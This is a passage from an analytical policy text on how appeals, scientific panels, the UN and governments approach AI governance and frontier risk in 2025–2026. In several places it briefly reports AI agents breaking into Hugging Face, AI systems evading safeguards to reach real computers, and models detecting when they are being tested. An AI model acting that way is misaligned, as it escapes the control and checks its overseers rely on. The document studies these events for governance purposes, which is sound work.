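
In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 800 public figures signed at the launch, and over 100,000 other people signed later.

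The signatories were more politically diverse than those of any earlier appeal about AI. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan behind "algorethics", also signed, as did Prince Harry, the computer scientists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

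At the same time, the institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either at all or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured the current fast and lightly regulated development. The institute commissioned the survey to support its own campaign, and few people would turn down proof of safety if they had to give up nothing for it. Some of the 64 percent might change their minds if waiting delayed a cure for a disease or gave China the lead. Independent polls also find that many Americans are worried about AI, so the survey probably reflects the direction of opinion, but it does not reliably show how many people would vote on the issue.

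Dean Ball, who had recently left his job as a White House AI adviser, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy. His criticism was fair, because the signatories set two conditions for lifting the ban but proposed no one to judge whether developers had met them. Scientists rarely reach a consensus by vote, and "strong public support" could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress.

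### The assembly at Castel Gandolfo

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War met from 14 to 16 July 2026. It was started by IPPNW, an international association of physicians against nuclear war, and the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, according to IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The latter had met in Chicago in 2025 and produced an appeal from 13 laureates and 40 nuclear experts, as UChicago News reported. The Pugwash Conferences were a partner in both events. The Domus Communis Foundation, whose president is a retired Vatican diplomat, and a dozen other institutions helped with the 2026 assembly, according to Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026).

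The Vatican hosted the first two days in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo. IPPNW attributes the choice to the church's opposition to nuclear weapons and to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, published seven weeks earlier. The programme moved between nuclear weapons and AI. Jody Williams, who led the campaign against landmines, joined the AI critic Gary Marcus and an Austrian ambassador on a panel about the ethics of war. Another session dealt with AI that escapes human control. Speakers that day included people from Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute, according to *Nobel laureates, experts discuss nuclear war and AI at Borgo Laudato Si* (de Carvalho, 2026).

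More than 200 people took part. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) lists 30 laureates and laureate organisations, 20 leading figures in AI, and 30 universities and research institutions, as well as former heads of state and government. Some reports describe the 30 as individual laureates, but the total seems to include organisations such as Pugwash. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that "over a dozen" laureates signed the declaration at Rome's city hall on the last day.

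Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the assembly. Aleteia writes that the participants as a whole affirmed the declaration, which would mean that some of these staff endorsed making their own employers liable for what their models do. But the signatories at the ceremony were the laureates, and no company committed to anything. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in that same day, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's staff at Castel Gandolfo had therefore probably discussed the loss of control over AI without knowing that their company had just experienced it.

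Each group at the assembly seems to have valued the other's authority. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, thought that hardly anyone but the Vatican could have gathered such a mix of people. "I might reach a million people. But the Pope can reach 2 billion", he said (Religion Watch, *On/File*, 2026). Andrea Ciucci, the chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, told Taboada and Torres Fonseca (*Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, 2026) that the text mattered particularly because Nobel laureates had signed it. Schmidt's figure is generous, since there are about 1.4 billion Catholics, and research on *Laudato Si'* suggests that a pope persuades far fewer people than he reaches. The Vatican's success in bringing people together is easier to show, since employees of three competing AI companies attended.

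### Who would have to act on the Rome Declaration

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) contains six principles. Four of its requests directly concern AI governance, and each depends on different people.

The participants declared that no organisation should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", and no government should permit it, without the means to monitor it and stop it. In this process, AI systems would design better AI systems, which would then design better ones, with no person doing any of the work. The Rome text is more permissive than the Beijing red line on self-improvement, which required human approval. A company could go ahead if it had a monitoring system and an off switch, and the participants did not say who would check that these worked. A company may also have the means to stop but fail to use them promptly, as California's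 attorney general alleges OpenAI did in September.

The second request is for governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI, through verification and internal and external evaluations. Companies can't easily do this on their own. One that slows down alone loses customers, and competition authorities might treat a private agreement between rivals to delay products as collusion. The American and Chinese governments would have to allow the slowdown and accept some way of checking each other's data centres. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that more than 1,300 people who work at frontier developers asked the US government for something similar two weeks later, and calls their request vague. The word "enable" is also vague, because governments could satisfy it by preparing for a slowdown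 without ever starting one.

The participants wanted developers to publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour and to be legally responsible if the models depart from them. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents of this kind, but legislators would have to create the liability and courts would have to apply it. The drafting is flawed because, if a company is liable only for breaking principles it wrote itself, its lawyers will advise it to promise very little. A careful company that sets itself strict standards could then face more lawsuits than a careless one. Legislators could avoid this by setting a minimum standard for all developers, which the declaration does not propose.

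The fourth request is that no automated system make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and that a treaty ban the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. Only the nuclear-armed states can do this, because they control the arsenals. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the basic idea in November 2024, which makes this request look like the easiest of the four to achieve. But *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a European Leadership Network commentary by Nikita Gryazin, points out that they did not define what it meant in practice. A president with six minutes to respond to a warning from an AI system might make the final decision and still have no real choice. Gryazin argues that leaders must know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to question it, and have time to disregard it. He recommends starting with hotlines, lower alert levels and notice of military exercises,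 which governments can agree on without a treaty.

The participants did not found an institution to pursue any of this. They supported the UN's new scientific panel on AI and called for "expanded research and dialogue to propose new institutional pathways". ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026) describes a working group at the assembly on "A New Architecture of Global Responsibility", whose subjects included world governance structures, AI regulation and talks between the United States, Russia and China. Three days is very little time to design an international body, and some might not have signed a premature plan, but the participants could have appointed a small group to continue the work and report by a fixed date, as the biologists did in 1974 when they called for a conference early the following year.

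### Uptake by governments and companies

No law, UN resolution or frontier developer's policy appears to cite the Rome Declaration. The organisers have since opened it to public signature on the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's page *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*. Most of the attention has come from arms control specialists, who were already sympathetic. Gryazin considers the declaration a useful starting point whose value depends on what governments and companies do next.

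Governments came closest to echoing these appeals on 21 September 2026, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada and South Africa. They wanted mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification, which is more specific than anything in the Rome Declaration. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not endorse the call.

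The appeals may have helped, since the leaders mentioned warnings from scientists and technology executives. But they also mentioned AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and gained access to real computers, which would have alarmed them even without the appeals. Personal contacts also played a part. In Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recalls that his Canadian counterpart agreed by text message within ten minutes.

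Some legislators have joined appeals after legislating on AI themselves. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's law on frontier AI, signed the call for red lines, as did Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. Their signatures show other politicians that people who have legislated on AI want international limits too. But the call cannot be credited with either law, because the AI Act was already in force when the call appeared and California's legislature had passed Wiener's bill about a week earlier.

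### What a signature is worth

Sceptics object that signing an appeal requires almost no sacrifice. Musk could ask for a pause while building a competitor to OpenAI, and Pachocki could call for red lines while still leading research at a company that was racing to build more capable models. Some signatories do not claim that their message is new. David Gross, a laureate in physics, said at the ceremony in Rome that the declaration's suggestions were simple and that people had heard them before, according to Lubov (2026) in *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*.

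Another objection is that a Nobel Prize gives nobody special insight outside the winner's field. Linus Pauling, who won the chemistry prize in 1954, later told the public that large doses of vitamin C helped cancer patients, but trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. The organisers of the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, held in Chicago, described laureates on its website as a "stand-in for the world's collective conscience". That description is hard to defend, because the physics and chemistry prize committees reward discoveries, whatever the winner's character.

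The objection is stronger against some parts of the appeals than others. Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods behind today's AI, and Jennifer Doudna, who signed the call for red lines, knows a good deal about engineered organisms. Whether a machine should decide to start a nuclear war is mainly a moral question, on which a bishop or a peace campaigner has as much right to an opinion as a programmer. Expertise matters most for the claim that developers could soon lose control of their systems, but the experts disagree about that claim, and more signatures from economists and actors won't resolve the disagreement.

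Defenders reply that appeals are meant to show governments where support lies, not to prove anything. A Republican senator who worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but he can see from Bannon's signature that he would not be alone. Publishing the list also helps because each politician then knows that the others have seen it. Pauling's career offers some support for this view. In January 1958 he gave the UN a petition against nuclear tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and five years later three governments banned most kinds of test. By then, however, researchers in St. Louis had also found radioactive strontium from the tests in children's teeth, which frightened parents more than a petition could.

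An appeal is a better signal when its signers risk or give up something by signing. An employee who publicly asks for limits on his own company risks his career, so Clinton's signature is more informative than Prince Harry's. Nobody who signed the appeals on AI had to give up anything comparable to the experiments that biologists postponed in 1974. If the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind jointly refused to work on fully automated self-improvement until outsiders could inspect it, governments would learn more from that refusal than from many more laureates' signatures.

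## Academies and scientific panels as assessors of AI

In a scientific assessment, experts review the existing research on a subject and report what they agree on, what they dispute and what nobody yet knows. Governments have relied on such reviews for decades to understand climate change and damage to the ozone layer. Experts disagree about whether developers could soon lose control of AI systems. Unlike an open letter, an assessment can show how much of that disagreement comes from missing evidence, because the experts writing it have to cite what they rely on.

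National academies of science assess AI on their own initiative. Governments have also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which first appeared in full in January 2025, and in February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a panel of 40 experts. All three efforts serve the first of the six functions, establishing facts. None can make rules, so their influence depends on whether people with power act on their findings.

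### What the academies recommended

The science academies of the G7 countries write joint statements for the leaders' summit each year. Expert groups draft the statements, and every academy must approve them (Royal Society of Canada, 2026). The academies presented that year's statements to President Emmanuel Macron on 19 May 2026, about four weeks before he hosted the summit.

The G7 Science Academies (2024) asked governments, in a statement devoted to AI, to promote "legally enforced standards for AI-generated content". Their *Advanced Technologies and Data Security* (2025) covered AI as part of a broader subject. It called for a "multi-level, holistic and human-centric" response and relied on the *International AI Safety Report* for its account of the risks. The three statements of 2026 concerned the Arctic, large satellite constellations and brain health (Royal Society, *G7 science academies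 release 2026 statements on addressing global challenges*, 2026), so the academies gave G7 leaders no joint advice on AI that year.

There is little sign that leaders followed the earlier advice. The academies submitted their 2025 statements a month before the Canadian summit, according to the Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2025 statements on advancing science for society* (2025). The leaders' own statement on AI that June was mostly about helping small businesses and public services adopt it. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a worldwide network of academies, has compared the academies' statements with the leaders' declarations to see how well they align. But alignment is weak evidence of influence, because academies choose subjects that leaders are likely to discuss. A specific recommendation that leaders adopted and nobody else had made would be stronger evidence.

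The US National Academies usually write much longer studies, on commission. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Defense Department to commission one on AI and biological risks. The committee reported in March 2025 that AI tools could help design toxins but that none could design a new virus from scratch. It recommended that federal agencies watch for the kinds of data a tool capable of this would need, and decide in advance what to check for once somebody had collected them. This was more useful to officials than the G7 statements because they could learn from it which evidence should change their minds.

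Britain's Royal Society has mostly supported work led by others. It hosted the IDAIS scientists in April 2026 and was one of the outside reviewers of the second *International AI Safety Report*. This role may suit an academy, which has few staff to test frontier models but can call on specialists in almost any science.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

Governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, and Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair it. The first edition was produced by 96 experts, according to the online encyclopedia entry of the same name. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February with contributions from more than 100.

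A writing team of over 30 people drafts the text, and specialists review early versions of the chapters. The full draft then goes to experts nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers in 2026. The writing team decides which comments to use, and no company or government can veto a sentence. The team doesn't recommend policies.

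The team includes people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, was one of the writers, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. A finding that both sides could accept carries more weight than a statement by either.

Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated experts for the 2026 edition, as did the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The United States nominated someone for the first edition but not for this one. Nominating an expert commits a government to very little, since the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent any government's views. Britain has done the most to support the work, providing much of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute.

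Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that much about AI's abilities and risks is uncertain. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. Models have also become more likely to detect when they are being tested, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of criminals using AI-generated content but little systematic data on how common or serious the harm is. They cannot say whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI agents' ability to find weaknesses in software. They also find it hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still hinders people seeking biological weapons.

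The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may act too late. No assessment can resolve this, because how much risk to accept in the meantime is a political choice. But legislators can learn from the report which risks are well documented and which are still forecasts.

### The UN panel and the vote on its members

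The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when they think one is necessary. They may not deal with military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons.

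The UN General Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the United States objected when the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank gave him a conflict of interest.

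The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" AI. The panel can hardly do either, since its members may not even recommend policy. Another American complaint, about the "nontransparent way" the UN chose the members, is stronger. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates. One of them, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, also coordinates the panel's secretariat. Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments had not wanted that office to run the secretariat.

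The members first met in March and finished a preliminary report within three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The United Nations (2026) released it on 1 July and expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The preliminary report covers far more than the *International AI Safety Report* does, including schools, farming, children's rights and the treatment of minority languages (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). In one of its examples, patients given antibiotics were told, in a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, that they had received intravenous insecticides. Frontier developers have little commercial reason to look for such errors, so the panel can contribute to the sixth function, representing those affected, as well as the first.

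The panel also says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, what it will do to employment, or how much it helps people who want to make biological weapons. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company policies, and found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. Claims that a particular kind of pledge or law makes AI safer therefore go beyond the evidence.

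The panel and the *International AI Safety Report* are less independent of each other than they look. Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the report. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the panel and advised on the report, and the panel cites the report for several of its main findings, including the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two therefore does not give a government two separate confirmations. The panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, announced the call for AI red lines in 2025, so a sceptical government could object that both co-chairs have campaigned for limits on AI. Qualified people with no opinions on the subject would be hard to find, but a published account of how the members settle disagreements, which Britain's delegate asked for on the day of the vote, would help to answer the objection.

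### What line-by-line approval gains and costs

Governments have much more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which they set up in 1988. They help choose its questions and comment on its drafts. Scientists write the full reports, which can run to thousands of pages. Government delegates then meet the scientists and go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. The scientists can refuse any wording that contradicts the full report.

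| | Who asked for the work | Who decides the text | Usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 academies' statements | The academies | Every academy | Yearly |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments at Bletchley | The chair and writers | Yearly |
| UN panel on AI | The General Assembly | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| IPCC assessments | Member governments | Authors for the full report, governments for the summary | Every six to seven years |

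A government cannot easily dismiss a sentence that its own delegate has accepted. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted any strong statement that people were changing the climate. Scientists and delegates tried one adjective after another for the human influence before settling on "discernible". The word was weaker than some of the scientists wanted, but even the oil exporters had accepted it, and negotiators could start from that wording in Kyoto two years later.

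Approval also lets governments remove material that embarrasses them. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut charts from a summary because the charts grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions had grown. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the lead authors, complained that the summary should be called a "Summary by Policymakers". The charts remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

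Government approval also does not guarantee later support. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a scientific report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. At the UN climate conference two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

For AI, the most serious drawback would be delay. An assessment begun on the IPCC's schedule when OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, would finish in about 2029. Some findings would probably also fail to win government approval. It is hard to imagine the American and Chinese delegates both approving the UN panel's warning that a concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability".

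During the negotiations on the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running it and choosing its experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence, and they largely prevailed. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that governments can spoil the science if they interfere and tend to ignore it if they are left out. One compromise would let governments propose questions and comment publicly on drafts, without giving them a veto. Bengio's team already takes comments from governments' nominees and still produces a report every year.

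### Whether climate assessments led to rules

The IPCC completed its first report in 1990, two years before governments adopted the UN climate convention, its second two years before the Kyoto Protocol, and its fifth a year before the Paris Agreement. Governments time the reports to be ready for negotiations, so this sequence alone does little to show that the reports led to the agreements.

Britain is a clearer case. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that the world would have to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by around 2050 to keep warming to 1.5°C. A week later British ministers asked their official advisers, the Climate Change Committee, whether the country's legal target was still adequate. The following May the committee recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June. This took less than nine months because a 2008 act had already created the committee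 and given ministers a way to change the target.

Most countries had no such arrangement, and global fossil fuel emissions are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. Rules seem to have followed fastest where someone already had a duty to respond to agreed facts. The NIH's control of grants had played a similar role for recombinant DNA research.

An experiment suggests that the kind of fact matters too. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported in 2012 on a game in which groups of ten students had to contribute enough money to avert a collective loss. Most groups succeeded when they knew exactly how much was needed, but nearly all fell short when they knew only that the amount lay within a wide range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made much less difference.

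The participants were students playing for small sums, not governments, but the result weakens the hope that better warnings about AI will bring about a treaty. Scientists may convince everybody that advanced AI is dangerous but be unable to say at what level of capability the danger begins. A panel that narrowed down that level for one risk, such as cyberattacks, might help negotiators more than another survey of all the risks.

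### Assessments that age within months

Six months after the US National Academies published their finding about viruses, new research challenged it. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team made and tested nearly 300 of these genomes, and 16 worked. The viruses can't infect people, and the researchers used a known virus as a template, so the committee may still have been right about designing a virus from scratch. But an official who had read only the committee's report would have had no reason to expect this result so soon.

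General assessments also go out of date quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) used evidence published before December 2025. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, systems could complete tasks four to eleven times longer by the time a third report was due, fourteen months after the cut-off date.

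Bengio's team has tried two ways to keep its report from going out of date. It published a short "key update" in October 2025, between the first and second full editions. It has also added forecasts, including four OECD scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress. Scenarios can remain useful after the latest test scores are obsolete, but a government can't tell from four widely different ones which to prepare for.

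The UN panel has tried thematic briefs. The first, on the Hugging Face break-in, appeared on 21 September 2026, less than ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the argument that three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version". Briefs appear quickly but go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

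The brief also shows how a definition can change a finding. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The panel defined it as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July break-in comes much closer to the panel's definition, since OpenAI did eventually stop its agents. The two documents are compatible, but a politician could quote either one to reassure or alarm people.

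Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel's brief treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of alignment, and so turned a question of liability into a technical mystery. This is a little unfair, because the panel said that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity. But it also made a judgement about priorities when it called the problem with training methods the "more insidious and grave concern". Courts and regulators can use familiar tools if poor security was the main cause, but nobody yet has a reliable fix if the training methods were to blame. The panel may be right, but its judgement influences policy even though it declined to recommend any.

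### Facts that only companies hold

Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission, but most of the important facts about frontier AI are held inside the companies that make it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that, apart from some disclosures the law requires, government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Developers also design most of the tests. The panel can do little about this because its mandate is to analyse existing research, and it has no power to demand documents or question witnesses.

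dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the UN panel's brief on the break-in cites about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had published the same figures in August, after its inquiry at OpenAI. The UN's account may be accurate, but governments that read it are still relying partly on what OpenAI let METR see.

The panel discusses several remedies. Outside evaluators could test models to a common standard, as independent bodies already do for medicines and aircraft, and trusted evaluators could examine a model's internal workings. So far, their access depends largely on each developer's consent. Companies could also publish anonymous data on how people use their systems, but there is no common standard for this. Incident reporting is further along. EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents,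 and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep public incident databases. However, these databases rely heavily on press reports, so they are likely to miss incidents that companies don't disclose.

### Experts with industry ties

By the Council on Foreign Relations' count, four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The count leaves out employees of companies elsewhere, such as the Russian bank that worried Ukraine. Many academics also depend on industry for grants or computing power.

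One of the four is Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind. On the day the panel released its brief, a journalist asked her about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quotes her reply that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa, who doesn't work for an AI company, said something similar at the same event, so there is no reason to think Barral was speaking for her employer. But Google has an obvious interest in calmer public debate, and listeners can't tell whether that interest influenced her answer.

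The General Assembly tried to deal with conflicts of interest by requiring candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution also calls for donors' contributions to be public, and the panel lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. But it omits two requirements that would be easy to add: that the UN publish members' interests, and that members withdraw from discussions that affect their employers.

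Excluding everyone from industry would be a mistake, since some of the people who best understand frontier models work on them. In his history of the ozone negotiations, Edward Parson found that engineers from companies using ozone-destroying chemicals were very valuable on the expert panels that advised governments from 1989. They worked out how their industries could give up the chemicals sooner than anyone had expected, and governments tightened the timetable. But the Montreal Protocol of 1987 already required cuts, so the companies needed substitutes and gained from finding them early. AI companies face no comparable treaty, so their experts have less reason to show that stricter rules would be practical. Until that changes, it seems safer to follow Bengio's team, which lets companies comment on a draft but leaves the decisions to the writers.

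### Who has to answer the experts

Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the panel's September brief, and 22 leaders called for control of frontier AI the day it was published. The timing shows that the panel was working on the right subject, but the leaders are very unlikely to have drafted their call in response to the brief. No government had to reply to it, and the United States, where most frontier developers are based, had voted against the panel's members.

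The European Union has come closest to giving scientists' findings an automatic effect. Under its AI Act, a separate panel of independent experts can send the European Commission a formal alert about a general-purpose model, and the Commission may then demand documents and evaluate the model itself. The UN would need a treaty to copy this, but the General Assembly could take a more modest step. It may reconsider the UN panel's terms in its 2027–28 session, and could ask every government that hosts a frontier developer to answer the panel's main findings in writing within a few months, as British ministers must answer the Climate Change Committee's yearly reports. The US government could refuse, but it would then have to explain which findings it disputed or admit that it had no answer.

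## Treaties, the United Nations and national law

Governments can make binding rules for AI companies and punish those that break them, which no church, academy or network of scientists can do. So far they have used this power mainly at home. Their joint efforts consist of a treaty with few duties for frontier developers, a UN forum, a series of summits and a planned US–China hotline. The firmest rules on frontier AI come from the European Union and three American states.

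### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 its ministers adopted a Framework Convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the members negotiated it for two years with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States and the Vatican. Representatives of civil society and academia also took part, but in early 2023 the governments moved the drafting into a group that excluded them.

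Countries that join the treaty promise that AI will be used in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each country may either apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks by other measures of its choosing. Campaigners wanted the treaty to cover companies in full, but several governments, including that of the United States, did not. The compromise kept those governments in the talks.

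The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries may exempt activities that protect national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. OpenAI was still testing its models internally when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a government could argue either way about whether the treaty would have applied.

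The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and doesn't appear to have reached that number. The signatories include the EU, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada, according to Newsbeast, a Greek news site. Sud.ua, a Ukrainian legal news site, reports that the European Parliament backed the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but that the EU's governments still had to approve it. The United States signed under President Biden, and the Trump administration is unlikely to seek ratification. Once the treaty is in force, its members will report to one another on how they apply it, without international inspectors.

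### What the Global Dialogue produced

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, in the same resolution as the scientific panel. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, calls the Dialogue the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations.

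The main product was a summary by the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which no government had to sign. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the chairs saw views converging: AI holds promise if countries weigh its benefits against its risks; gaps in computing power, skills and infrastructure need investment; human rights, especially children's, matter at every stage; and nobody can govern AI alone. None of these points would require a frontier developer to change what it does.

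The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the session. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Governments also disagreed among themselves. EJIL: Talk! notes that the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. The scholars think universal access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments, which would be worth having but would not restrain a developer.

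Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She had already urged governments and companies not to wait for a global framework before protecting children (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027. After that, its mandate runs out unless the Assembly renews it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

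Even so, the Dialogue included many countries that smaller forums had left out. Another UN initiative that week, the AI for Good Global Commission, was less representative. The UN's telecommunications agency set up the commission, which brings together heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker reports that it has no members from civil society or academia, and that critics protested in an open letter.

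### From Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks.

The later summits covered a broader subject. In Paris, in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and put the needs of poorer countries first. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026) records that Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for transparent "glass-box" safety rules, while Brazil complained that a few countries held most of the computing power. The United States endorsed the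 final declaration this time, but it was voluntary.

The summits became easier for governments to support as they moved away from frontier risks. Their most useful results for frontier AI are still the *International AI Safety Report* and the promises AI companies made in Seoul.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, said it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to disclose.

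Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report).

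VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Its meaning is also unclear, since even an officer who approves a computer's list of targets without checking it is involved in the decision. Taiwan's United Daily News reports that the two governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, with Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge.

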